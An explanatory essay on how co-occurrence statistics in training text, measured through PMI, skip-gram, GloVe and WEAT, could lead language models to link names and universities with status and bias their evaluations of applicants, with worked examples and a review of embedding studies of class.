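# How word associations in training text lead language models to infer a person's status

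## How text statistics could bias a judgement about a person

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. People use such models to assess other people, for instance by scoring job applications or drafting recommendations, and patterns in the text might be one reason these assessments are unfair. Some surnames, universities and employers may appear near words for high-ranking jobs more often than others do. If a model learns that pattern, an applicant whose name or university fits it could receive a better assessment than the application deserves.

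Two applicants for a post as a research scientist could have identical degrees, publications and work histories but different names, such as John Smith and Juan Carlos Rodriguez. They could instead share a name and differ only in university, with one having studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the other at the Universidad de Guayaquil in Ecuador. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes comparisons of this kind, using these names and universities among others, and requires each model to finish with a score from 0 to 10. If Smith scored 8 and Rodriguez 7 in the first comparison, their records would not explain the difference.

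### How a text predictor produces a score

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

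The model produces a score in the same way. Where the number belongs, it assigns a probability to 7, to 8 and to every other token, based on the preceding text, which includes the applicant's name. If, to use invented numbers, 7 and 8 each had a probability of 50 per cent with one name, but 40 and 60 per cent with another, the average scores over many runs would be 7.5 and 7.6. A name can therefore shift a judgement slightly even when the model writes nothing about the name.

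The probabilities come from training on a large body of text, called the training corpus. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of that text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that the developers generated them for training. Where they used an earlier language model to do this, patterns in its output can enter the corpus alongside those from other sources.

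A language model learns much more than grammar by predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example sentence about the square root of 4 that could teach a model arithmetic. Another of their examples begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he", and a model trained on many such sentences might link professors only with men. Training rewards correct prediction in both cases, and a pattern in who usually holds a job can improve prediction as much as a fact of arithmetic does.

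A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word and is learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words from similar contexts get similar vectors, so a surname that often appears near mentions of ambassadors and bank chairmen might get a vector closer to the vectors for those titles than other surnames do. Researchers can also measure co-occurrence in the corpus directly, for instance with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words co-occur and how often they would if they were independent. "Association" can mean a pattern of co-occurrence in a corpus, closeness between vectors, or a tendency in a model's answers. One can be present without the others, so a claim about association is clear only if readers know where the association was measured.

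After pretraining, developers post-train the model to follow instructions and meet standards of conduct. They show it many questions with good answers, and they let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Post-training could teach a model to decline to guess a person's background, or to ignore a name when scoring, while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining unchanged. It could also introduce new preferences.

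### Status, and what people mistake for it

Status is a person's perceived social rank, as signalled by occupation, class, education or institution. Ridgeway (2014), in *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating it as inequality of honour, esteem and respect, separate from inequality of money and of power. A badly paid professor, for example, may have high status but little money or power. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, add that status is like a reputation because it consists of what others jointly believe about a person or group, and that it attaches to colleges and nations as well as to race, gender and class background. This is one reason to look for status in text, since beliefs that many people share tend to show up in what they write.

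Social class overlaps with status. Researchers usually measure class by education, income and occupation, or by asking people to place themselves on a social ladder. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) describe these measures and argue that language technology research has mostly neglected class while giving plenty of attention to gender and age. A typical job application shows education and occupation but not income, so any inference about the applicant's class starts from partial information.

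Race and gender can signal status but are distinct from it. According to Ridgeway, widely shared beliefs in the United States rank white people, men and the middle class as more competent than people of colour, women and the working class. A name that suggests an applicant's race may therefore lower the applicant's perceived rank. It may also evoke stereotypes about language, citizenship or temperament that have little to do with rank, and either effect could lower the applicant's score. One way to separate the two effects is to vary class within a single racial group. Gaddis (2017) used first names that Black mothers in the United States give their children. Highly educated mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, and less educated mothers names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A gap between Nia's score and Tanisha's would be hard to attribute to race if both names suggest a Black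 woman equally strongly, which a researcher has to check.

Status is especially hard to separate from competence because beliefs about status are largely beliefs about who is competent. Ridgeway, in the encyclopedia entry *Status*, describes status rankings as creating advantages in perceived competence "over and above what would exist without the ranking". This suggests a test, which is to remove the ranking, keep the person's abilities the same, and see whether the judgement changes. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, separates rank from ability experimentally. Two copies of the same model, and so equal in ability, do a task together, one labelled a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee. In other runs, Barkett pairs a stronger model with a weaker one so that rank and ability can vary independently.

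Status bias here means a change in how a person is evaluated that is caused by their perceived status, while the relevant evidence stays the same. *Seeing Stars*, a paper on Major League Baseball umpires, offers an unusually clear example because it compares the umpire's call on each pitch with the pitch's objective quality. An umpire would be biased if he called the same pitch more favourably because a celebrated pitcher threw it. Such a pitcher may also throw more good pitches, and calling those correctly is not bias. Speer (2025), in *Incorporating status bias into prejudice research*, instead uses the term for a tendency to prefer high-status groups to low-status ones. A model could show that preference, for example by writing more warmly about surgeons than about cleaners, and still score every individual application fairly.

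Status bias is harder to identify in applications than in pitches because a university signals status but may also be evidence of a graduate's ability, which selective admission and good teaching could reflect. An evaluator with no other information might defend preferring the MIT graduate on those grounds, though this defence would hardly apply to a preference based on surname. The defence weakens as the evaluator sees test results, publications and samples of work, and it is very weak when the task is to judge a paper that the evaluator has in full. Anyone who alleges status bias over a credential therefore has to specify which evidence counts as relevant and how much of it the evaluator had.

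### The argument in four premises

The route from text to biased judgement breaks into four premises:

1. Text links some names and credentials to high-status roles more than others.
2. Training stores these links in the model.
3. Reading a name or credential activates them.
4. The activated link changes the evaluation while the relevant evidence stays fixed.

People often add that deleting the link would remove the bias. Each of the four premises can be true while the next one is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

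Researchers can test whether text links names to status by counting how often each name appears near words such as "minister", preferably in the corpus that the model learned from. Developers of most commercial models keep their training corpora private, which makes open releases such as the one that accompanies *K2-Horizon* valuable. The counts have to allow for how common each name is, because a very common surname will appear near "minister" thousands of times even if it has no particular link to the word.

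A model may learn little from a link between a name and a status in its training text. The name may be too rare, or it may belong to ministers in some documents and murderers in others. Showing that the model learned the link requires examining its vectors or its answers after training. Showing that the text caused it also requires either retraining on a corpus in which the link is different, or tracking the link across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and comparing its growth with the text the model had processed by then.

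A language model that has learned an association does not necessarily use it when judging a person. "Washington" is a city, a president and a common surname, and the surrounding words determine which associations the model uses. Likewise, a model might readily answer when asked which university a surname suggests, yet not make that connection when the surname appears above a work history. Showing that the association is active requires evidence from the model as it processes the application, either from measurements inside the network or from unprompted inferences about the applicant in its output. The form of the question also matters, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) separates the associations a model expresses when it must answer from the inferences it still makes when it may decline. Both are measurements of output, and Abdullah X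 notes that they leave the model's internal representations unexamined.

A model may infer that an applicant comes from a wealthy family without changing the applicant's score. The instructions may tie points to specific achievements, the evidence in the file may be strong enough to determine the score, or post-training may have taught the model to disregard such inferences. Testing whether the inference affects the score therefore requires a matched comparison, in which applications differ only in their signs of family wealth.

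The four premises together are not enough to establish the claim about deletion. Even if a stored link between a university and high-status jobs raises scores, the model may get the same information from other details, such as an email address, a rowing club or a supervisor's name. Deleting the link may also remove knowledge that the model needs, since a model that had lost every connection between MIT and engineering would be worse at many legitimate tasks. Supporting the claim would require removing the link, repeating the matched comparison, and checking what else the model can no longer do.

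### Changing one thing at a time

A matched comparison changes only the name or credential in otherwise identical material. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) connects this method with a test that the US Supreme Court applied to sex discrimination in 2020: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Social scientists had long used the method to test employers, sending fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and counting the replies.

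Language models suit the method even better than employers do. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice. A model can process both versions in separate sessions, with no memory of the other, so a researcher can take the difference for each record:

difference = score (record, name A) − score (record, name B)

The average of these differences over many records is the estimated effect of the name. Each application must also be scored several times, because a model that chooses its tokens randomly can give the same application different scores. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), the two profiles in a pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in first and last names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve versions of each résumé, covering two genders and six racial or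 ethnic groups, and varies pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases together with the name. This is more realistic, because real résumés reveal identity through several details at a time, but any difference can't be attributed to a particular detail without further testing.

Changing a person's name in a text can change several of the reader's assumptions about them. Replacing John Smith with Juan Carlos Rodriguez alters the person's likely ethnicity, and perhaps their presumed first language, nationality and class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, discuss this as a failure of "information equivalence", in which a cue meant to convey one attribute also changes people's beliefs about others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) makes the same criticism of language-technology research in particular, and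 also objects on ethical grounds to treating names as stand-ins for race or gender.

Some philosophers think choosing better names cannot fix the problem. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu have argued that race is partly made up of social norms about names, schooling and work, so nobody can change a person's race while holding all of those fixed, even in a theoretical model. Mossé and colleagues reply that race can be a higher-level description of such features, as red is of crimson and scarlet. On this view, changing a person's race always involves changing some lower-level feature, and researchers have to state which features they count. The reply extends fairly naturally to status. A degree from MIT is both a sign of high status and part of what makes a person's status high, so swapping the university changes that part while leaving family, accent and occupation the same.

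A difference in scores may also have nothing to do with identity. Keita and colleagues list other things that can shift a model's output, including the number of tokens in a name, the wording of the prompt and edits with no demographic meaning. A matched comparison can therefore show that the name mattered without showing whether status was the reason or whether the effect came from the training corpus. To narrow down the cause, Abdullah X compares upper-class Chilean surnames with common ones and with rare surnames chosen only for their rarity. If the rare surnames shifted the scores just as much, unfamiliarity would explain the effect just as well as status.

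## From word counts to vectors and predictions

Whether text links a name to high-status roles and whether a model stores that link during training both depend on how strongly the words are associated. The oldest measures of association count how often two words appear together. One of the most popular methods for producing word embeddings comes close to compressing those same counts, though the embeddings look very different.

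### How often two words meet

The formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures co-occurrence relative to chance, is:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability that a short stretch of text, called a window, contains both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities that it contains each one. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits, and each extra bit means the ratio is twice as large. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1989) proposed the measure as a cheaper alternative to asking thousands of people which word "doctor" brings to mind. In 15 million words of Associated Press news, "doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, while "is" followed by "doctors" scored less than 1.

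Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000,000 windows. Names A and B each appear in 1,000 of them, and "surgeon" appears in 2,000. If names and jobs were independent, we would expect each name to appear with "surgeon" in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 windows.

| | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Windows containing the name | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, windows containing "surgeon" | 20 | 1 |
| Number expected by chance | 2 | 2 |
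| PMI with "surgeon" | log₂(20/2) ≈ 3.3 bits | log₂(1/2) = −1 bit |
| Probability of "surgeon" given the name | 2% | 0.1% |

A surname ten times as common as A would have a PMI of zero with the same 20 co-occurrences, since chance alone would produce that many.

The two PMIs differ by 4.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is 20. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) prove that a difference in PMI equals the logarithm of such a ratio in general. They also give a formula for the uncertainty, which depends mostly on the smaller count. Here, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 2.7 to 149. The corpus therefore gives good evidence that A has the stronger link with "surgeon", but very little evidence of how much stronger it is.

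B's negative PMI means even less. When chance predicts two co-occurrences, there will be one or none about 41 per cent of the time, so B's count doesn't suggest that writers avoid using B near "surgeon". Church and Hanks ignored any pair of words that appeared together five times or fewer, a rule that would exclude B altogether. They also warned that their corpora were too small to show that two words appeared together less often than chance would predict. Corpora are now far larger, but many surnames are still rare in all of them.

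### Words that never meet

Two words have a first-order association when they tend to appear together, and a second-order association when they tend to appear with the same other words, whether or not they appear together. *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2025) illustrates the difference with "boat" and "dock", which often appear together, and "boat" and "ship", which may seldom appear together but share many neighbours.

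If a name C never appears near "surgeon", its PMI with "surgeon" is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which is useless in a calculation. Researchers often use positive PMI instead, which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, explain the intuition with the example that people readily associate snow with Canada but struggle to name things that do not go with it.

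Each word can now have a row of positive PMIs, one for each word it might appear near. With invented values and only four such context words, the rows might be:

| | hospital | patient | operation | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Name C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Name D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

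cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. C is very close to "surgeon", with a cosine of 31/33.2, or about 0.93, even though the two never appear together. The cosine for "surgeon" and D is about 0.08.

The people called C might be surgeons whom writers describe as consultants, but they might equally be patients, who are also mentioned near "hospital" and "operation". A high cosine between a surname and a prestigious job is therefore weak evidence that the text presents people with that surname as having that job.

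Some vectors capture even more remote links. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, generated artificial words that shared no neighbours but whose neighbours had neighbours in common. Positive PMI vectors represented these words as unrelated. Skip-gram, a method that learns shorter vectors, gave them practically identical directions, with an average cosine of about 1, compared with 0.21 for words without this connection. The overlap was far neater than any in real text, so the experiment shows that skip-gram can capture such links, but not how often it does so for surnames.

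### How skip-gram learns its vectors

Skip-gram is part of word2vec, software from a team at Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced the version known as skip-gram with negative sampling. It learns by telling pairs of words that occurred together in the text from pairs that the program made up. The procedure has six steps:

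1. The program drops very rare words, such as those with fewer than five occurrences, so some surnames never get a vector. It also thins out very common words, discarding each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001.
2. It moves through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. For every word it picks a distance at random, up to a set maximum, so close neighbours form pairs more often than distant ones.
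3. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in question and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. Call these w and c.
4. For a real pair, such as A with "surgeon", the program calculates the probability that the pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)). It then adjusts both vectors slightly to raise that probability.
5. It draws k random contexts for A and adjusts the vectors to lower the probability for those pairs. Common words come up more often in the draw, in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of 3/4. Mikolov and colleagues suggest a k of 5 to 20 for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.
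6. It repeats this throughout the corpus. Researchers then usually keep the word vectors and ignore the context vectors.

*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) explains that the made-up pairs are necessary because, without them, the program could get a nearly perfect score by giving every word the same long vector, which would make every pair look real. The paper also suggests a reason for having two vectors per word. Words seldom appear next to themselves, so a single vector would need a low dot product with itself, which is impossible because that product is the square of its length. Goldberg and Levy write that they "don't really know" why the method produces useful vectors.

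### What the vectors store

Levy and Goldberg's factorisation paper, from the same year, supplied part of the answer. Real occurrences of a pair push w·c up and made-up occurrences push it down, so training settles where the two balance. In the example corpus, A appears with "surgeon" 20 times. Chance alone would produce the pair about 2 times, so with k = 5 the random draws produce it about 5 × 2 = 10 times. Of these 30 occurrences, 20 are real, so the dot product settles at ln(20/10), or about 0.7, which gives a probability of 20/30. For B, 1 occurrence in 11 is real, and the dot product is ln(1/10), or about −2.3.

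In general, the best value for each pair is:

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

with both logarithms to the same base. Subtracting log k shifts every pair by the same amount, so the twentyfold gap between A and B remains. If every PMI in the corpus stood in one enormous table, with a row for each word and a column for each context, skip-gram would in effect be splitting that table into two smaller ones, the word vectors and the context vectors. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix.

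The proof assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of all the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) states that this requires vectors with at least as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, and their longest vectors had 1,000 numbers. With k = 5, skip-gram's score on its training objective fell 39 per cent short of the optimum for vectors of 100 numbers and 7 per cent short for vectors of 1,000. The proof also assumes that the made-up contexts are drawn in proportion to word frequency. Raising the frequencies to the power of 3/4 changes the PMI formula slightly.

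When the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every word pair, training gives priority to frequent pairs. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes the result as approximately a weighted fit, in which errors on more frequent pairs have more weight. A rare surname's associations with other words are therefore most likely to differ from the counts. Its vector may depend more on the general pattern of similar words than on the few sentences in which it appears.

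The formula also applies to a word vector and a context vector. Most studies of bias instead use the cosine to compare two word vectors, so they mainly measure second-order association. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words similar vectors, though in practice it does.

GloVe, another widely used method, starts from the counts themselves. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, build it on ratios of conditional probabilities like the one between A and B. In their corpus "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", while "fashion" was about equally likely near both. GloVe chooses vectors so that

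w · c + b(w) + b(c) ≈ log (number of times w and c meet)

where b(w) and b(c) are adjustable numbers for each word and context. *Why So Down?* (2019) reports that these numbers closely track how common the words are, so what remains for w · c is roughly a form of PMI. GloVe gives more weight to larger counts, up to 100. Under its standard weighting, B's single meeting with "surgeon" would count about a tenth as much as A's 20. Pairs that never meet have no weight, so training never pushes C's word vector away from the context vector for "surgeon", as skip-gram's made-up pairs would.

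The choice of method may matter less than its settings, such as window size. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) found that much of the advantage of embeddings over older count-based vectors came from such settings, and that count-based vectors improved similarly with the same settings.

### Measuring status along a direction

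Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) describes how sociologists subtract "man" from "woman" to get a line from masculinity to femininity, then look at where other words fall along it. A direction for occupational status could be found by subtracting "porter" from "surgeon", ideally averaging over many such pairs.

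The projection of a vector v on a direction d is the length of v's shadow along d:

projection = (v · d) / |d|

If d were (3, 4), a name with the vector (2, 1) would have a projection of 10/5 = 2, and a name with the vector (−1, 2) would have a projection of 1. The first name would lie further towards the "surgeon" end. Some debiasing methods subtract the component along d from the vector.

A direction reflects every difference between the words at its two ends. "Surgeon" differs from "porter" in status, but also in its links with universities, surgical instruments and perhaps men, and a name could score highly because of any of these. Averaging over many pairs of jobs cancels only the differences that vary from pair to pair. Higher-status jobs generally require more education, so the average would still include differences in education.

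### Direct or indirect association

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that the cosine is a poor measure of bias in a corpus because it counts irrelevant shared neighbours. "Nurse" and "she" share the neighbours "woman" and "girl", which concern gender, but also "midwife", which is another job. When they looked at what made "CEO" seem male, the most influential neighbours included "billionaire" and "banker". The same problem would affect surnames, as with the patients called C.

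They therefore measured first-order association, using the word and context vectors together to reconstruct how strongly each job was associated with words such as "she" and "he". They compared the results with the share of women in each job in the United States, using one list of 40 jobs and another of 96. With skip-gram, replacing the standard cosine measure with the first-order one raised the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.66 on the shorter list and from 0.59 to 0.67 on the longer one. The correlations rose even more with positive PMI. With GloVe, however, the cosine measure did slightly better on the shorter list, at 0.60 against 0.56.

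Valentini and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their PMI measure correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in various jobs, and skip-gram and GloVe both correlated at 0.71. They prefer PMI mainly because people can interpret it. In their Wikipedia corpus, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones, whereas a difference between two cosines has no plain meaning.

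Second-order measures work better with sparse data. A rare surname might appear near "cardiologist", "anaesthetist" and "consultant" but never near "surgeon". A cosine can still detect the surname's association with "surgeon", which a direct count would miss unless the researcher included all the related titles.

Indirect association can also reveal a link that direct counts miss. Apsel and Jones searched 67 million words of web text for ten associations that an earlier study had found in GloVe vectors. The earlier study used the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares average cosines between sets of words. Nine of the ten were statistically significant in first-order (direct) counts and five in second-order (indirect) counts. The link between mental illness and words for temporary rather than permanent things appeared only in the second-order measure. All three tests that compared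 typically White and Black American names were significant in first-order counts, but only one was in second-order counts. So direct counts are a sensible place to start for names, and a cosine is most useful when a name is too rare to count.

### What changes in a language model

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. During pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that after a particular opening, "surgeon" comes next 2 per cent of the time. If we score only whether "surgeon" comes next, a model that gives it a probability of 2 per cent has an average loss of 0.14 bits, and one that gives it 0.1 per cent averages 0.20 bits. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Pennington and colleagues show that the original skip-gram objective, without the shortcut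 of made-up pairs, has the same property.

PMI can be converted into these conditional probabilities by multiplying a word's overall frequency by 2 to the power of its PMI. For A and "surgeon", this gives 0.2 per cent × 10 = 2 per cent. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) uses this relationship to build a language model from the PMI between the next word and the text before it. For a transformer, that text may be thousands of words long and will almost never have occurred before. There are usually no previous cases to count, so the model has to generalise from text that is similar in relevant ways.

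In a transformer, a word's representation also changes with its context. Skip-gram gives "Washington" one vector for the city, the president and the surname. A transformer starts with one vector per token too, but then passes it through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, weighted by their content and position. The vector for a surname can therefore differ after "the surgeon, Dr" and after "the patient, Mr", even though both phrases suggest a hospital.

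A stated fact can outweigh a name in a model's predictions. A surname might make "surgeon" ten times as likely when the text offers no other clue. But in an application that lists twelve years' work as a hospital porter, the next job title depends mostly on that history, and a model that relied on the surname would predict such documents badly. The name could have more influence on words that the work history does less to determine, such as the adjective that follows "I would describe this candidate as".

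### "She is not a nurse"

A simple count treats "she is not a nurse" the same as "she is a nurse", because "she" appears near "nurse" in both. Skip-gram does no better, and it may not process the word "not" at all. If "not" makes up 0.4 per cent of a corpus, skip-gram's formula for thinning out frequent words removes 95 per cent of its occurrences before any word pairs are formed.

A transformer processes "she is not a" and "she is a" as different contexts and can learn different probabilities for what follows each. The later sentences matter more, because after a text says that a woman is not a nurse, it is likely to mention her real job, and a model that ignored "not" would predict that passage poorly. Training therefore leads the model to account for negation, but only to the extent that negation changes what people write next. If the passage is set in a hospital either way, much of the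 vocabulary will be the same, and accounting for "not" will improve the predictions only slightly.

The count is still partly right, however. People rarely deny something unless someone might believe it, so "she is not a nurse" suggests that somebody took her for one. If writers correct this mistake more often about women than about men, the count is good evidence of a stereotype, even though it is misleading about the women's jobs.

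### What nobody writes down

Surgeons are awake when they operate, but hardly anyone writes "the surgeon was awake". This mismatch between how often something is true and how often people mention it is called reporting bias. "Drunk" might well have a higher PMI with "surgeon" than "awake" does, because a drunk surgeon is unusual enough for people to write about.

A well-trained language model would also correctly give "awake" a low probability after "The surgeon was", because its task is to predict what people write, and people rarely write that a surgeon was awake. If asked whether surgeons are awake during operations, the model could still answer yes, since many descriptions of surgeons cutting, stitching and giving instructions imply it. The probability of a word is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model would infer about a person.

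Reporting bias can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a corpus describes 800 male surgeons and 200 female ones, and writers mention the surgeon's sex for 1 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, because they find female surgeons more remarkable. "Male" then appears with "surgeon" 8 times and "female" appears with it 20 times. If the two adjectives are equally common overall, the PMI with "surgeon" is 1.3 bits higher for "female" than for "male", although four in five of the surgeons are men. Pronouns are less affected because English grammar calls for "he" or "she" whether or not the writer finds the person's sex interesting.

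This complicates the case for first-order measures. Rekabsaz and colleagues judge a measure by how well it matches employment statistics, and they explicitly assume that text reflects the real distribution of jobs. Where writers dwell on exceptions, an accurate measure of the text would match those statistics less well.

Class background may be particularly prone to reporting bias. A profile of a surgeon is likely to mention her father's job if he was a miner, but may leave it out if he was a banker. A corpus could therefore link "surgeon" more strongly with "miner" than with "banker" even if far more surgeons came from bankers' families.

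## What large text collections associate with high and low status

Researchers measure what writers associate with high and low status by training word embeddings on a large collection of text and examining the vectors. Most of these studies look at first names and occupations rather than surnames and universities, so they test only part of the first premise, that text links some names and credentials to high-status roles more than others.

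### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure how quickly people sort words into categories. On average, people respond faster when male names go with career words and female names with family words than with the opposite pairing. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the idea to vectors by replacing response times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. For each target word w it calculates

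s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and it then compares the two sets of targets with an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

Suppose two male names have s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have 0.02 and −0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.045, and d is about 1.8. With sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. If all four s values were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8, because it measures the difference between the means relative to the standard deviation. A large effect size can therefore come from very small differences in cosine.

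A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and finds how often the difference between the groups is larger than the difference between the original groups. Eight male and eight female names can be divided in 12,870 ways.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.41 for names from an earlier IAT. The effect sizes were 1.50 and 1.28 in two versions of the test that used names from an experiment in which American employers more often called back applicants with White-sounding names. Caliskan and colleagues point out that these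 figures are not comparable with effect sizes from human IATs, because the "subjects" are words and not people.

None of these results measures status directly. A name can have pleasant connotations without suggesting high rank, and the career words included "salary" and "office", which apply to a receptionist as much as to a chief executive. Testing for status would require attribute sets such as the names of high-ranking and low-ranking jobs.

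### Class as a direction

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, measured class more directly. They built a direction for affluence by averaging over pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor", "affluence" and "poverty", and "prosperous" and "bankrupt". Golf and tennis, for example, fell on the rich side and boxing on the poor side. They built directions in the same way for education, social status, cultivated taste and employment (from worker to owner).

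As a check on the method, 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, including occupations, foods, sports and first names, from 0 for "very working class" to 100 for "very upper class". The average ratings correlated with the affluence projections at 0.53 for vectors trained on books, 0.57 for web pages and 0.58 for news. For ratings of masculinity and femininity, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.90.

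A correlation of 0.58 means the projections account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The vectors therefore reflect, in part, what people consider upper class, but they could easily misplace a single word. In an earlier version of the study, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) suggested that people disagree more about class than about gender, and that "rich" and "poor" may not capture class as well as "man" and "woman" capture gender. The survey also asked about class rather than wealth, which is what the direction measures.

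First names gave a much better match on race. Wherever the survey found a clear difference in how Black or White two first names seemed, the Google News vectors put the pair in the same order. This is good evidence that text carries the racial connotations of names, but it doesn't show whether text separately links names to class.

Class is also a small part of what the vectors contain. In the 2018 version, the class direction accounted for 0.47 per cent of the variance in the Google News vectors. An average direction would account for 0.33 per cent, because the vectors have 300 dimensions.

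### What writers link with wealth

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained separate vectors on books from each decade of the twentieth century and compared the directions with one another. In the 1900s, affluence aligned most closely with cultivated taste and status, and only weakly with education. By the 1990s, it aligned most closely with education.

In the first half of the century, education was associated with wealth only because it was associated with refinement. Of two words with equally refined connotations, the one more associated with education tended to be slightly less associated with wealth. By the end of the century, education was strongly associated with wealth regardless of refinement. The name of a university in recent text may therefore suggest money as well as learning.

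Employment had a much weaker connection with affluence throughout the century than taste and status did. Writers seem to have conveyed wealth more through what people bought and enjoyed than through business ownership, even though owning a business is an obvious way to become rich. In the texts, affluence was also slightly associated with femininity, although men earned and owned more. "Perfume" and "jewels", both strongly feminine, were among the ten nouns most associated with affluence in the 1900s. Kozlowski and colleagues connect this with the economist Thorstein Veblen's account of wives and daughters who displayed the wealth of their husbands and fathers.

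### The order of occupations

A researcher who builds a class direction has to decide in advance which words define class. Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020), in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding*, avoided this by comparing occupations only with one another. They took the vectors for 204 occupations, trained on a huge archive of web pages called Common Crawl, and calculated the cosine between every pair. For example, the cosine was 0.61 for "doctor" and "cardiologist" and 0.11 for "cardiologist" and "barmaid".

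They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that would account for most of the similarities. Each occupation gets a number on each scale, called a loading, and the researchers interpret the scale by seeing which occupations have high and low loadings. For comparison they used the International Socio-Economic Index (ISEI), which ranks occupations by typical education and income. With three factors, the results were:

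| Factor, as interpreted | High loadings include | Low loadings include | Correlation with ISEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional power and knowledge | chairperson, professor, ecologist | bricklayer, plasterer, barmaid | 0.71 |
| Knowledge and education | historian, biologist, philosopher | waitress, cleaner, driver | 0.59 |
| Power and organisation | commissioner, treasurer, mayor | tattooist, potter, animator | 0.45 |

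The first factor put 75 per cent of all pairs of occupations in the same order as the ISEI, compared with 50 per cent for random ordering. When Kmetty and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors trained on news, Wikipedia and other web text, the loadings on the first factor correlated with the original loadings at 0.97. They did not use the ISEI as an input to the factor analysis, but they did use it to compare solutions with different numbers of factors. In the two-factor solution, the second factor correlated with the ISEI at 0.79, so the strength of the match depends somewhat on the number of factors chosen.

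Kmetty and colleagues call the ISEI a prestige score, but it reflects schooling and pay rather than how much people respect an occupation. Other scales are based on prestige surveys and would be closer to status in the sense of esteem.

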